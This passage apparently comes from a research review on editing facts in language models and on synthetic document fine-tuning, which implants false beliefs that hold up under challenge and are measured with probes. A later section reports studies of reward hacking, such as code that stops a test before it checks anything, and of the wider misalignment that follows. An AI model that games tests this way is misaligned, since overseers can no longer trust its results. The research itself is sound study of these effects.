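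The same gap appears in a weaker form for facts learned in pretraining. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time. For example, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother, but not Cruise as Pfeiffer's son. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) reports that GPT-5, on a different set of questions, recalled 82.9% of facts in the usual direction and 74% in reverse. On multiple-choice questions, the reverse direction was no harder. The paper concludes that models know the link in both directions but fail to recall it. This conclusion may be too strong, because the options supply the missing name. A model that sees "Tom Cruise" among the options can use the fact that his mother is Pfeiffer, without a stored link from Pfeiffer to Cruise.

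The failure is not an absolute limit of autoregressive models. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) raised a one-billion-parameter model's accuracy on reversals from near zero to 50% by changing the makeup of its training data.

### How well edits work under realistic conditions

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, found that editing methods often fail to install even the edited fact itself, although the early benchmarks were built on the assumption that they could. They used six methods to correct Llama-2-7b-chat's answers to questions it had got wrong, and on average the edited model then answered 38.5% of them correctly, compared with about 96% reported in earlier work.

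Much of the difference came from how researchers scored the answers. In the older tests, the scoring program gave the model the correct beginning of the answer and checked only whether it predicted the next token, a practice called teacher forcing. The program also cut the output off at the length of the correct answer, which hid whatever followed. One edited model correctly answered that April Fools' Day ends at noon on "April 1st", but then added "ends at noon on April 2nd". For ROME edits to Llama-3-8b, letting the model stop by itself reduced accuracy from 95% to 48%. After 1,000 successive edits, average success fell to about 10%.

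Much the same team (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) then showed in *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing* that ordinary fine-tuning works better for editing facts than earlier results had suggested. Editing researchers had usually trained a model on one fact until it learned it, then moved on to the next, and the later facts overwrote the earlier ones. The team instead went through the whole list repeatedly, as is normal in training. For 1,000 edits to an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, this change alone raised success from 75% to 99.7%. With further adjustments, they installed 100,000 facts in a model with 72 billion parameters. It answered 99.8% of the trained questions correctly, and its average on general tests fell only from 64.8% to 62.5%.

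However, that model's accuracy on reworded questions was 57.6%, and neither study tested the consequences of the statements. Fine-tuning can therefore reliably teach a model a very large number of statements, but this doesn't establish whether the model can draw conclusions from them. Better training could in principle have solved that problem too.

### Why a fine-tuned fact does not reach the next step

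*Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (Shi, 2026) reports that fine-tuning on input-output pairs did not teach language models to revise their beliefs. The paper separates two kinds of question that MQuAKE scores usually mix. Suppose an edit makes a novelist a citizen of Japan. If the question asks for the citizenship of the person who wrote a certain novel, the answer is "Japan", the word the model was trained to produce. Fine-tuned models answered 81 to 89% of such questions correctly. If the question asks for the head of state of the novelist's country, the model has to use Japan as an intermediate step. Fine-tuned models scored 30% on 213 questions of this kind.

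The table gives the results for these 213 questions when the models had to answer without writing out any reasoning. The first row shows how often an unedited model could answer the same kind of question from its original facts.

| Model or training method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model, original facts | 54% | 51% | 52% |
| Plain fine-tuning on the new fact | 30% | 30% | 30% |
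| Fine-tuning plus practice questions by another model (CaKE) | 27% | 34% | 31% |
| Fine-tuning plus practice questions by the same model | 34% | 38% | 38% |
| Fine-tuning with Shi's extra loss (LEGIBLE) | 71% | 62% | 63% |

The wrong answers show two kinds of failure. After an edit that moved the origin of gelato to Portugal, the model still gave Rome as the capital of the country where gelato originated, so it was still using Italy. After an edit that made the skater Yulia Lipnitskaya a citizen of Latvia, it gave "Latvia" as the official language of her country, repeating the trained word even though it is not a language.

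Shi traced the problem to where fine-tuning changes the network. When a model reads "the country where gelato originated", its middle layers form a representation of that country, and later steps use it to look up the capital. Fine-tuning left this representation about as far from the new country as before. It mostly changed the layers near the output, which choose the word. To test this explanation, Shi took the representation the original model forms when it reads the new country's name in a neutral sentence, and inserted it into the edited model. Accuracy on a fill-in-the-blank version of the questions rose from between 21 and 28% to about 55% on Qwen2.5, for every fine-tuning method tried. Inserting the representation of the old country or an unrelated country gave at most 20% on any model.

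The remedy, LEGIBLE, adds this target to the training:

loss = usual loss + 3 × (distance of the phrase from the new entity + movement of other subjects)

The first distance shrinks as the representation of "the country where gelato originated" approaches that of Portugal. The second term discourages changes to the origins of other things. The training data contained no chained questions, but the edited models answered them more often than the original models did with their own facts. Under stricter scoring, which rejected answers that also named the old answer or the intermediate step, LEGIBLE scored 45 to 53% and plain fine-tuning scored 11 to 21%.

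This is strong evidence that pretrained models can use new facts, despite the failed edits. They can do so if the change reaches the representation that later steps depend on, but the usual training loss does nothing to ensure that it does. The result resembles Niu's finding that edits in small models carried over to the second fact if the network worked that fact out afresh.

It still falls short of belief revision. Each question names the edited link, as in "the country where Lipnitskaya holds citizenship", which points the model to the changed fact. Asking which language Lipnitskaya grew up speaking would not do this, and a sensible reasoner might not change that answer anyway. After a LEGIBLE edit, the models also lost between a third and just over half of their correct answers about the same relation for other subjects, though they lost more after plain fine-tuning.

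### The same fact in the prompt

A simple alternative to editing is to put the new fact in the prompt. Cohen and colleagues began each question with "Imagine that", followed by the edit, and this scored 29 points higher than ROME on LLaMA. Prompting was still ahead in *On Scope Classification and Current Knowledge-Editing Benchmarks* (2026). A system that looked up the edited fact and added it to the prompt scored 44% on RippleEdits with Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 14 to 17% for three methods that change weights or add trained components.

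These comparisons involve facts that contradict what the model has learned, and the words "imagine that" can also prompt it to pretend. For a cleaner comparison, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues used information that no model could have seen in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025). They either fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Flash on this information or placed it in the prompt, then scored the model by which of several possible answers it assigned the highest probability.

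Fine-tuning on the invented celebrities from the reversal experiment produced almost no correct reversals, but the model got nearly all of them right when the whole dataset was in the prompt. Putting the data in the prompt also helped with nonsense syllogisms, such as inferring "All troff are yomp" from "All glon are yomp. All troff are glon." Fine-tuning did better than chance on these, possibly because some valid conclusions resemble common word patterns.

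The difference makes sense because a sentence in the prompt stays available while the model answers. If the question mentions a film title, the model can find that title earlier in the prompt and pick up the name next to it, whether the name comes before or after the title. After fine-tuning, the sentence is gone, and the model has only a changed tendency to produce certain words after others.

Lampinen and colleagues also found cases where the gap was smaller. They built a richer dataset from real categories and properties but replaced the words with invented ones, so that dogs became "gruds" and mammals "abmes". Fine-tuning alone gave some correct reversals on this dataset. Other statements in the data could support the same conclusion, much as knowing that eagles have wings makes it easier to guess that they are birds. When the only fact in the data about a category was which larger category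 it belonged to, the prompt helped very little.

Putting facts in the prompt has other limits. GPT-3 correctly answered only 31 to 69% of the RippleEdits logic questions with the edit in its prompt, often because it declined to answer. Lampinen and colleagues had to leave seven-eighths of the documents in their largest datasets out of the prompt, partly because the model handled long prompts poorly. They tested only one model, and their invented facts did not contradict anything it believed, so the experiment does not show how well either method displaces an old belief.

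### Training on consequences worked out in advance

If a model can draw a conclusion from a fact in its prompt, researchers can add that conclusion to the training data. Lampinen and colleagues had a language model rephrase and reverse each sentence. They also gave it the full dataset and asked for every consequence of each document, one document at a time. Fine-tuning on the original text plus these inferences closed most of the gap between fine-tuning and having the data in the prompt, and on several tests it did better than the prompt.

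The original data contain "femp are more dangerous than glon", and the added data might contain "glon are less dangerous than femp". This works because the loss now has terms for the reversed sentence, so the model learns it like any other. Lampinen and colleagues connect this to what the psychologist Tania Lombrozo calls learning by thinking. Thinking can make information easier to use, even though it adds nothing that was not already implied.

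The conclusions have to enter the weights, though, and whether they do depends on the form of the training examples. *New News* (2025) compared several kinds of training data that a model can generate for itself from a news item, and question-answer pairs worked best. But when the news item came before the training examples, the model learned almost nothing. Presumably it could read the answers from the prompt, so little had to be stored in the weights.

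In all these cases, something other than the trained model arguably did the revising. A generator had already produced the conclusion that glon are less dangerous, and training stored it. In Shi's experiments, practice questions raised accuracy only where the answer already appeared in the practice text. On the 213 questions that needed a further step, CaKE did no better than plain fine-tuning, and questions that the model wrote and answered itself added only 4 to 8 points. If augmentation had taught the models to infer the consequences of a change, those scores should have risen much more.

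Research on reversed questions suggests the same conclusion. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (2026) examined models that had learned to answer such questions by filling in hidden parts of sentences. The ordinary next-word model had zero reversal accuracy unless training sometimes hid the first name in the sentence. Even in the successful models, the internal representations of "A is greater than B" and "B is less than A" remained far apart, which suggests that the models stored two separate facts rather than one they could use in both directions. This distance is indirect evidence about storage, but it is consistent with the models' behaviour.

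Fine-tuning a model on inferences it has drawn from a new fact could still count as belief revision if the whole procedure is considered, including the step where the model reasons about the fact in its prompt. People also revise in stages. Someone who hears that a friend has moved to Lisbon may only realise a day later that they can no longer have their weekly lunch, and will then remember it without having to work it out again. On this view, the system of model and training program seems to revise some of its beliefs, though the reasoning happens in the prompted step and not in the gradient steps.

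A generator has to find the conclusions that matter, and there may be very many. Cohen and colleagues give the example of moving Rome from Italy to France, which changes the country of the Colosseum and the language people speak in Rome, among other things. If the generator misses a conclusion, the model keeps its old answer. Stored conclusions also resemble Abe's two separate beliefs about the steel subsidy. If an editor later moves Rome back to Italy, nothing in the training connects the Colosseum to that correction, so the editor would probably have to generate the consequences and train the model on them again. Training on whole documents that assume the new fact supplies many more consequences, but it raises the same question about who inferred them.

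### Leaving the inference until someone asks

A model may not need to store the consequences of an edited fact. If it can recall that the novelist is now a citizen of Japan and who heads the Japanese state, it can work out the novelist's head of state by writing down the first fact and then recalling the second. This written reasoning, called chain-of-thought, copies the fact from the weights into the prompt, where the model uses it much better.

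Shi's figures suggest how much writing out both facts could help. The edited models recalled the new fact 97 to 100% of the time, and the original models knew 86 to 91% of the second facts. If errors on the two facts were independent, a model that wrote out both would be right about 83 to 91% of the time, compared with 30% when it wrote out neither.

Zhong and colleagues tried an early version of this on GPT-J, and chain-of-thought raised accuracy after ROME edits from 7.4 to 19.9%. The gain was small, and GPT-J was a poor candidate because written reasoning did not help it answer questions about its original facts either. Their own method, MeLLo, kept the edits in an external list and did not change the weights. It had the model split each question into smaller ones and checked every provisional answer against the list. It outperformed the methods that edit weights by a wide margin.

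Today's reasoning models are far better than GPT-J at working through steps, so the reply is probably stronger now, but there is little direct evidence for this. Lampinen and colleagues left reasoning models to future work. Shi edited Qwen3-8B, which can reason at length before it answers, but allowed it only ten tokens per answer on MQuAKE, too few for any reasoning.

Reasoning cannot recover every consequence of an edited fact. When a question reverses the fact, the model may fail at the first step, because the film title does not elicit the director's name. It would have to generate candidates and check each one, which is feasible only if the list is short and the name is not obscure. The model must also recognise that the edited fact is relevant. A question about the head of state of someone's country makes it obvious that the country must be identified first. But if the model has memorised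 that Prince's siblings include Tyka Nelson, and an editor changes who Prince's mother is, the model can still answer a question about his siblings from memory, and nothing prompts it to check whether that answer still holds.

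## Training on many documents that assume a claim is true

Synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF) trains a model on the consequences of a claim, which a single input-output pair leaves out. Developers choose a claim, have a language model write thousands of varied documents that treat it as true, and train another model on them. Safety researchers use the method to study how a model would act if it believed something false, such as that nobody was testing it.

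### From one claim to 40,000 documents

*Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) tested SDF on 24 false claims, mostly with the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3. One claim was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F.

For each claim, they started with a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the claim is true, including background, supporting reasons and some implications. Such a description can settle questions that changing the claim alone leaves open, such as whether a year on Earth would still last as long if gravity weakened with the cube of distance. A language model then listed kinds of document, such as news articles and textbooks, generated ideas for each kind, wrote the documents and revised each one once. This produced 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each and cost about $80 per claim.

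Every document began with the same short tag, and the experimenters mixed in 40,000 ordinary web pages. Without these two measures, the model tended to bring up the claim when answering unrelated questions. The loss is the same as for an input-output pair, with the tag as the input and the document as the output, so SDF uses the same training rule as a single-fact edit. If SDF gives a model a belief that also changes its answers to related questions, gradient descent cannot be the reason single-fact edits failed to do so.

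However, SDF involves much more training. Hase and colleagues trained for 40 steps on one pair, whereas one pass through 40,000 documents in batches of eight takes 5,000 steps. To separate the effect of the data from that of more training, Slocum and colleagues kept the number of texts at 40,000 and varied how different they were from one another. At one extreme, every text was a paraphrase of the original description. Models trained on these paraphrases did about as well as models trained on more varied texts when asked directly about the claim, but much worse on questions and tasks that involved it only indirectly, so the content of the data matters as well as the quantity.

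The format of the data matters less. Slocum and colleagues also trained models on invented conversations in which a user asks a question and the assistant's answer reflects the false claim. This worked as well as training on documents when the loss covered both sides of the conversation, but less well when it covered only the assistant's answers, which is the usual practice. The false claims were very easy to instill in OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, which the experimenters could train only on conversations. A large and varied set of input-output pairs can therefore change a model's beliefs, although a single pair cannot.

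### Three measures of belief depth

Slocum and colleagues use "belief depth" to mean how closely an implanted claim behaves like knowledge from pre-training. They measure it by whether the model uses the claim in related tasks, maintains it when challenged, and represents it internally the way it represents true statements.

They compared SDF with two alternatives, prompting and direct editing of the weights. For prompting, they had another model write 20 persuasive system prompts (instructions that precede a conversation) and used the most effective one. For direct editing, they used AlphaEdit, a newer method of the same general kind as ROME, and broke each description into many short edits. A language model judged whether each answer fitted the false version of the world or the true one, and the experimenters discarded ambiguous answers.

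The related tasks for the baking claim included writing software for a smart oven and estimating what bakeries spend on equipment maintenance, since hotter ovens may wear out sooner. Models usually used the false claim after SDF or with a persuasive prompt, except when it was obviously false, but they mostly did not use it after AlphaEdit.

A judge can give a model credit for using an implanted claim even if the model inferred little from it. One false claim was that traders unconsciously place orders at prices that follow the Fibonacci sequence, and its description included an invented hedge fund whose predictions had improved by 23%. When asked to estimate the tuition revenue of graduate programmes that combine psychology and finance, the SDF model cited the hedge fund and arrived at $66 million. The prompted model also mentioned the Fibonacci theory, but its estimate was $23 million, almost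 the same as that of the AlphaEdit model, which did not use the theory. These are single examples, but they show that an answer can mention the implanted claim without basing its estimate on it.

Other results are harder to attribute to repetition. The models' answers in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean matched the false claims, although every training document was in English. A model that had learned a false law of gravity also changed its estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars.

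SDF differed most clearly from prompting when the experimenters challenged the models. In August 2022, Kansas voters rejected an amendment that would have removed abortion protections from the state constitution, but the synthetic documents said it had passed by 52% to 48%. The experimenters told the model that it had just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer from common sense. The SDF model still answered that the amendment had passed, while the prompted model gave the true result. Most beliefs implanted by SDF also survived four rounds of debate with another model, and survived the model being asked to find errors in a text that stated the claim.

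Longer reasoning made little difference. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model was told to look for contradictions and could write up to about 1,200 tokens before answering, but it changed sides in at most 10% of cases. The beliefs may have been deep, or the model may never have learned to question what it remembers. A high robustness score is not always a good sign, because a model that revises beliefs well should give way to a good argument. But the opponent's main argument in the Kansas debate, that a narrow vote could not have had such immediate legal effects, was a poor reason to change sides.

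For the internal measure, Slocum and colleagues trained a probe to distinguish true from false answers to general-knowledge questions, then applied it to the implanted claims. After SDF, the probe usually classified the false version as true and the true version as false. But it did the same for prompted models, which readily dropped the claim when challenged. A model may therefore pass this test only because it is temporarily treating the claim as true.

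In a stricter test, they implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in an eight-billion-parameter Llama model and trained probes to tell true from false on these topics and 20 others. They tested each probe on a topic left out of its training. They implanted true claims as well as false ones so that a probe couldn't succeed just by recognising traces of synthetic documents.

| Kind of false claim | Example | Belief under challenge | Result of the stricter probe test |
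|---|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ended | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Usually survived | Probes missed all of the claims |
| Earlier event | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Usually survived | Probes missed three of five |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Usually survived | Probes detected the claims |
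| Obvious falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Often gave way | Probes detected the claims |

The first row is weak evidence of revision because the model had no earlier belief about those events and found many of the false versions plausible even before this training. A probe's success doesn't prove that the model disbelieves a claim, because the probe may have detected a trace of the words expressing surprise, which were unusually common in the synthetic documents.

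In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) later looked for signs of disbelief more directly, using a tool that estimates which words a model's middle layers are steering it towards. They measured how strongly words like "false" and "wrong" appeared. In an eight-billion-parameter Qwen model, these words appeared when the model processed false claims. After SDF, they still appeared for other false claims but not for the one in the training documents, so the training had apparently stopped the model from internally treating that claim as false.

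### Where SDF fails

After SDF on the false inverse cube law of gravity, the model used that law to solve physics problems. But when the experimenters showed it a text stating the law and asked what was wrong, it correctly identified the law as false. SDF models also did badly on the obvious falsehoods when they could compare full descriptions of the false world and the real world.

By the AGM standard, a model may accept the claim without asking whether the documents are trustworthy, but it has to give up whatever contradicts the claim. SDF seems to come close to this for the Kansas vote, since the model gave up the true result and defended the false one under several kinds of pressure. For gravity, the model could still use the old law, and the wording of the question determined whether it used that law or the new one. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) suggests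 that whether a belief varies with context probably depends mostly on what the belief is about, rather than on how the model acquired it. The difference between the Kansas and gravity results fits that suggestion, since the same method was used for both.

### Whether neighbouring beliefs move

A small experiment with Llama 3 models of three and eight billion parameters used a probe to track beliefs related to the implanted one. The experimenter trained each model on one of three false claims, such as that a new dwarf planet was discovered in 2024. The probe then estimated the probability the model gave to statements that the claim should make more likely (such as that schools had updated their science curricula), to the negations of those statements, and to unrelated statements.

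The results were mixed. Training on false baking instructions raised the smaller model's probability for the claim itself from 0.27 to 0.80, and its average for neighbouring statements from 0.48 to 0.75. In the larger model, the probability for the claim rose from 0.09 to 0.47, but the average for neighbouring statements stayed at about 0.46. When the claim was instead that the results of calculations depend on one's location, the larger model's average for neighbouring statements rose from 0.44 to 0.60, and its average for their negations fell from 0.54 to 0.28. The smaller model's wider changes are not clear evidence of better revision, because its probabilities for unrelated statements also changed.

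The model's confidence moved more for beliefs that started high or low than for those that started near 0.5. This need not conflict with the difficulty of implanting obvious falsehoods, because the two experiments measured different things. A neighbouring belief that starts at 0.05 can rise a long way and still end below one that started at 0.5. Noise in the probe would also pull extreme readings towards the middle, but the unrelated statements showed no such pattern.

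Training on each of the three false claims made it harder for the probe to tell true statements from false ones in general. In the larger model, the probe's average difference between the two fell from 0.88 to between 0.67 and 0.78. But training on mathematics problems also reduced it, to 0.75, so the drop may not have come from the claims being false, since any large change in the kind of training text could have a similar effect.

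*Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning*, a 2026 ICML workshop paper, reports narrower effects from SDF. Training on documents about factory farming, the gig economy and excessive medical diagnosis changed the sentiment of a model's answers to directly related questions, but not its answers to loosely related ones or its behaviour in practical tasks. In a separate experiment, the effects of training on conversations that expressed liberal or conservative opinions weakened as questions moved further from politics, but the training still influenced the model's results on a task that measured gender bias.

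This does not directly contradict Slocum and colleagues. Someone who believes that cakes bake at 450°F has to program an oven differently. But someone who learns more about factory farming may reasonably give the same answer to a loosely related question. The two kinds of training are also hard to compare because they differed in subject as well as format.

### Whether the model weighs what it reads

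Bayes' rule gives a standard for how much a pile of documents should change a belief. Odds are the probability of a claim divided by the probability of its negation. After n independent documents,

log posterior odds = log prior odds + log r₁ + log r₂ + … + log rₙ

where rᵢ is how many times more likely document i would be to exist if the claim were true than if it were false. Suppose the odds against a claim are 1,000 to 1 and each document is twice as likely if the claim is true. Ten documents then bring the odds to about even, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. An uninformative document has an r of 1 and changes nothing.

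SDF fits one part of this formula. Slocum and colleagues found that, on most tests, the probability a model gave to a false claim beforehand explained nearly 60% of the variation in how well SDF implanted it. The more plausible claims usually took hold after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, while obvious falsehoods needed more. But ordinary training would produce much the same pattern without any weighing of evidence, because text that starts out very improbable takes more training steps to become probable.

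The values of r are a better test because they should depend on who wrote a document and why. Slocum and colleagues rewrote the documents to attribute the claims to well-known institutions, plausible invented ones, or no identifiable source. This made no clear difference to what the models believed.

They then placed a notice at the top of every document stating that it was synthetic and meant to make a language model believe something false. A reasonable reader would give such a document an r of about 1. The notice reduced belief in the obvious falsehoods but had little or no effect on belief in the other claims, even when a longer version identified which parts were untrue. The original model easily recognised that the documents were false when asked, but training did not use this ability.

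For the more plausible claims, many passes through a small set of documents worked about as well as one pass through a large set. This also departs from Bayes' rule, under which rereading the same document should not change a belief.

The source of the evidence had more effect when the evidence was in a prompt. After SDF, the experimenters gave the models a detailed account of the truth, which changed their answers least when it appeared in the system prompt and most when it appeared to come from a web search. However, search results that supported the false claim moved the original model's answers about as far in the wrong direction. The models' answers depended on how authoritative the text looked, and their prior knowledge did little to stop false text from changing them.

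One change to the training did prevent the false beliefs. The experimenters trained a model on conversations whose system prompt stated the false facts and told the model to pretend they were true. Once they removed that prompt, the model answered truthfully. Slocum and colleagues suggest that the training changed a role the model was playing without changing its usual beliefs. Another possible reason is that the model could easily predict the answers from the prompt, so training had little to store in its weights, as in the *New News* experiments. That is probably not the whole explanation, because the longer notices also summarised the false story, and models trained with them still came to believe it.

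These results support the view that SDF can produce a deep belief without the model weighing any evidence for it. A more modest view is that SDF is a large-scale version of training on consequences that another model has inferred in advance, since the original description already contains implications of the claim and thousands of documents elaborate on them. If so, we would expect varied documents to help, as they do. The answers in other languages and the estimates about distant planets suggest that the model infers some consequences itself, though nobody can be sure how many without knowing what every document contained.

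A cleaner test would remove one consequence of the claim from all the documents and then ask the model about it. If the model gave the answer that follows from the claim, it would have applied its new belief to something it had not read. It still would not have had good reason to accept the belief.

### Effects on the sense of what is real

SDF can also damage beliefs unrelated to the chosen claim. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, call one such effect "reality drift". They trained models on synthetic documents about AI systems with unusual habits, such as a strong concern for animal welfare. The documents mentioned invented companies and products. They then gave the models prompts such as "Is Tavoxidine real or fictional? It is" and compared the probabilities of "real" and "fictional" as the next word.

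Before SDF, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model rated real things, on average, 87 percentage points more likely to be real than made-up ones. After SDF, the difference was 31 points. The made-up names in this test had not appeared in the documents. The probability the model gave to Harry Potter being real rose from 1% to 55%. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the difference between real and made-up things fell from 78 to 23 points.

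A likely explanation is that treating unfamiliar names as real makes documents about invented companies easier to predict, so training reinforces that general habit as well as the specific belief. Probes showed a less dramatic change, however. In the Qwen model, the probability they assigned to made-up things being real rose only from 45% to 50%, while the probability for real things fell from 76% to 60%. The model may have become less certain about what exists and more likely to answer "real", without coming to believe that Harry Potter is real.

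Nutter and colleagues found that much of the damage depends on when SDF takes place. Developers usually apply it to a finished assistant, whose later training on conversations and human ratings it can disrupt. The alternative they propose, called grafting, trains on the documents using the earlier pre-trained model and then adds the resulting change in weights to the finished one:

grafted weights = finished weights + (pre-trained weights after SDF − pre-trained weights)

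Grafting kept the difference between real and made-up things at 70 points in the Qwen model and 66 in the Llama model. In a test with five false facts, it avoided 73% of the drift on made-up things, but the implanted beliefs were somewhat weaker, scoring 82 out of 100 compared with 93. The same documents can therefore implant a belief nearly as strong with much less damage elsewhere, which suggests that accepting the claim does not have to cause that damage.

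Beginning each document with a tag, as Slocum and colleagues did, also removed much of the drift. It lowered the average probability the Qwen model gave to made-up things from 59% to 28%, but it also weakened the trained habits. Højmark and Scheurer (2026), in *Practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning*, left out the tag because they wanted the implanted knowledge to come up easily. Sutradhar and Roger also found that ordinary SDF blurred the distinction between real and invented things, while training one model on many claims, each stated in the prompt, mostly preserved it.

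### When an implanted belief meets later training

A belief should also affect what someone learns from later experience. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) tested this with reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the intended task, for example by writing code that ends a test program before it checks anything. Models that learn to do this sometimes become misaligned in other ways, such as being more willing to deceive people. Earlier work had found that prompts used during training can prevent this spread if they describe reward hacking as acceptable. Jose and Stastny asked whether implanting the same idea before that training would also prevent it.

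Researchers trained the 70-billion-parameter Llama model on about 56,000 documents that described reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws in their tests. The model then passed belief tests adapted from those of Slocum and colleagues, including a debate, and came to judge its own reward hacking more favourably. Next, the researchers rewarded it for passing tests on 103 coding problems, but these tests were wrong, so the model could pass them only by cheating.

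The implanted belief did not prevent the wider misalignment. On a combined misalignment scale from 0 to 1, the SDF models scored between 0.37 and 0.55 after this training, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that had received neither the documents nor the prompt. Part of this difference existed before the training on coding problems, because SDF had already raised the score on one of the misalignment tests. Models trained with the prompt scored about the same as models that had never learned to cheat.

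SDF did influence later learning when the idea was new to the model. Another 19,000 documents associated reward hacking with consequentialism, the view that results determine whether an act is right. After learning to cheat, the model trained on these documents gave consequentialist reasons more often, while a model that learned to cheat without training on them did not. Jose and Stastny conclude that SDF can add a new association but has trouble overriding an old one, even when the model's answers suggest that it has succeeded.

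They used only one model and one set of coding problems, and whether cheating is acceptable is partly a question of values, so the result may not apply to beliefs about cakes or elections. The comparison with prompting also has a simpler explanation. The prompt was in the model's context every time it wrote a cheating solution, but nothing ensured that the implanted belief influenced any of those solutions.

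## Training on answers that imply a belief never stated

Synthetic documents state the chosen claim repeatedly. Other researchers train models on answers that someone with a certain belief would give, without ever stating the belief. If the model then gives answers that fit the belief on other subjects, the training must have changed something those answers all depend on, though it is less clear that this is a belief.

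### Reactions to a late bus

Cognitive behavioural therapy is based on the psychiatrist Aaron Beck's theory that core beliefs about oneself shape what a person thinks, notices and does. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) used this theory in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* to predict how training would change language models. They chose three pairs of opposite beliefs: worthless or worthy, unlovable or lovable, and incapable or capable.

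The team started with 173 everyday situations, such as a late bus, and ten questions asking for an immediate reaction, such as "What went through your mind?" GPT-4o wrote short first-person replies as someone who held each of six beliefs, about 343 replies per belief. At most 1.2% of the replies contained words naming a belief. The situations and instructions were the same for all six beliefs, so only the replies differed. The team then used LoRA to train six versions of each of ten models, which had between 1.7 and 70 billion parameters.

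Clinicians measured the result with a questionnaire they wrote, which describes 96 situations and offers six replies to each, one per belief. The model's "choice" is the reply it gives the highest average log probability per token. Nine clinicians who had not seen the answer key matched 79.5% of the replies to the intended belief, compared with 17% for guessing. The main results come from 60 questions of kinds that did not appear in training, such as how a person copes or explains why something happened.

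Before training, the models chose each belief one time in six on average. Afterwards, they chose the trained belief 31 to 41% of the time. Only part of this increase was a general shift in mood. Among replies with the same positive or negative tone as the training, 46 to 52% chose the trained belief, compared with 33% for an even split. The exception was training on "unlovable", which increased choices of "worthless" more than choices of "unlovable". The clinicians often confused those two beliefs as well.

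During training, the instructions described the model as an ordinary person talking with a counsellor. Wu and colleagues repeated the questionnaire with no instructions and with the standard instruction to be a helpful assistant. All ten models favoured the trained belief over others of the same tone under the original instructions and in both new settings, but in the new settings the shift was only 44 to 88% of its original size.

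The team also predicted which pair of beliefs would most affect each of several behaviours. The table gives the difference, in percentage points, between the negative and positive belief in a pair across five sets of trained models.

| Behaviour | Pair predicted to matter most | Effect of that pair | Effect of the other two pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stating a need of one's own | Worthless/worthy | −15.3 to −6.9 | −7.9 to −0.6 |
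| Answering "I don't know" | Incapable/capable | +6.8 to +15.8 | −0.6 to +7.4 |
| Stopping after being told an answer is wrong | Incapable/capable | +9.2 to +13.9 | +0.1 to +12.5 |
| Expecting bad treatment from others | Unlovable/lovable | +11.6 to +14.7 | +8.1 to +12.3 |
| Giving up on hard problems | Incapable/capable | +9.4 to +20.9 | −1.6 to +14.4 |
| Accepting an unfavourable division | Worthless/worthy | −18.5 to −0.2 | −26.1 to −1.1 |

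The first two predictions held in every set. Without the "I don't know" option, the "incapable" models answered about as many questions correctly as the "capable" ones, so they had not lost any knowledge. With the option, the "incapable" models chose it 2.7 to 5.6 times as often on questions that both had answered correctly without it. The phrase "I don't know" appeared in only four of their training replies.

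The results did not support other predictions. The unlovable/lovable pair had no clear behavioural effect of its own, and agreement with a user's wrong answer did not change. Contrary to the prediction, models with positive beliefs accepted unfavourable divisions more often.

### Supplying the belief without training

To check whether these effects were side effects of fine-tuning, Wu and colleagues put the belief in the prompt of a model that had not been fine-tuned. They wrote it as a single sentence, as a description of a person, or as that description with some of the training replies. The questionnaire answers shifted towards the belief in all ten models. They then tested four behaviours in four models, and prompting reproduced the effect in 14 of the 16 cases. Both failures involved the incapable/capable pair in Qwen3-8B, where fine-tuning raised "I don't know" answers by 15.8 points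 and the best prompt raised them by 2.2.

Two very different ways of supplying the belief had similar results, which is good evidence that the content of the belief causes the behaviour. The description of a person is a weak test by itself because it named some of the patterns that the questionnaire measures, but the single sentence often worked too. The control can't distinguish believing something from playing a part, since an actor told to play an insecure student would also say "I don't know" more often.

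Some other results do not look like the effects of a belief. Someone who feels incapable should show it most when competence is at stake, as in an exam, but the models did not express a belief more strongly in the situations it concerned. When the researchers subtracted the score each reply received after the neutral prompt "Say something", the shift in an eight-billion-parameter Llama model fell from about 22 points to 6 and was no longer specific to the trained belief. Most of the shift therefore came from the model becoming more likely to say certain kinds of thing whatever the prompt. The researchers did not test whether contrary evidence would change the models' answers.

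### Economics answers and views on other subjects

Training data that looks like ordinary subject knowledge can also cause broad shifts. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, a workshop paper at the machine learning conference ICML, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) had Claude Opus 4 answer each of 200 economics questions from a right-leaning, a left-leaning and a balanced viewpoint. The answers were in dry academic prose, factually defensible, and mentioned no parties or politicians. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on each set of answers, then had a language model score the fine-tuned models' answers on other subjects from 0 (right-leaning) to 1 (left-leaning).

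On subjects such as criminal justice and the environment, the left-leaning data moved the scores 0.17 to the left on average, and the right-leaning data moved them 0.19 to the right. Answers to control questions, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing or tedious, hardly changed. Training on 62 practical business questions had an effect about three-quarters as large. The shifts were smaller in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3, at 0.09 and 0.04.

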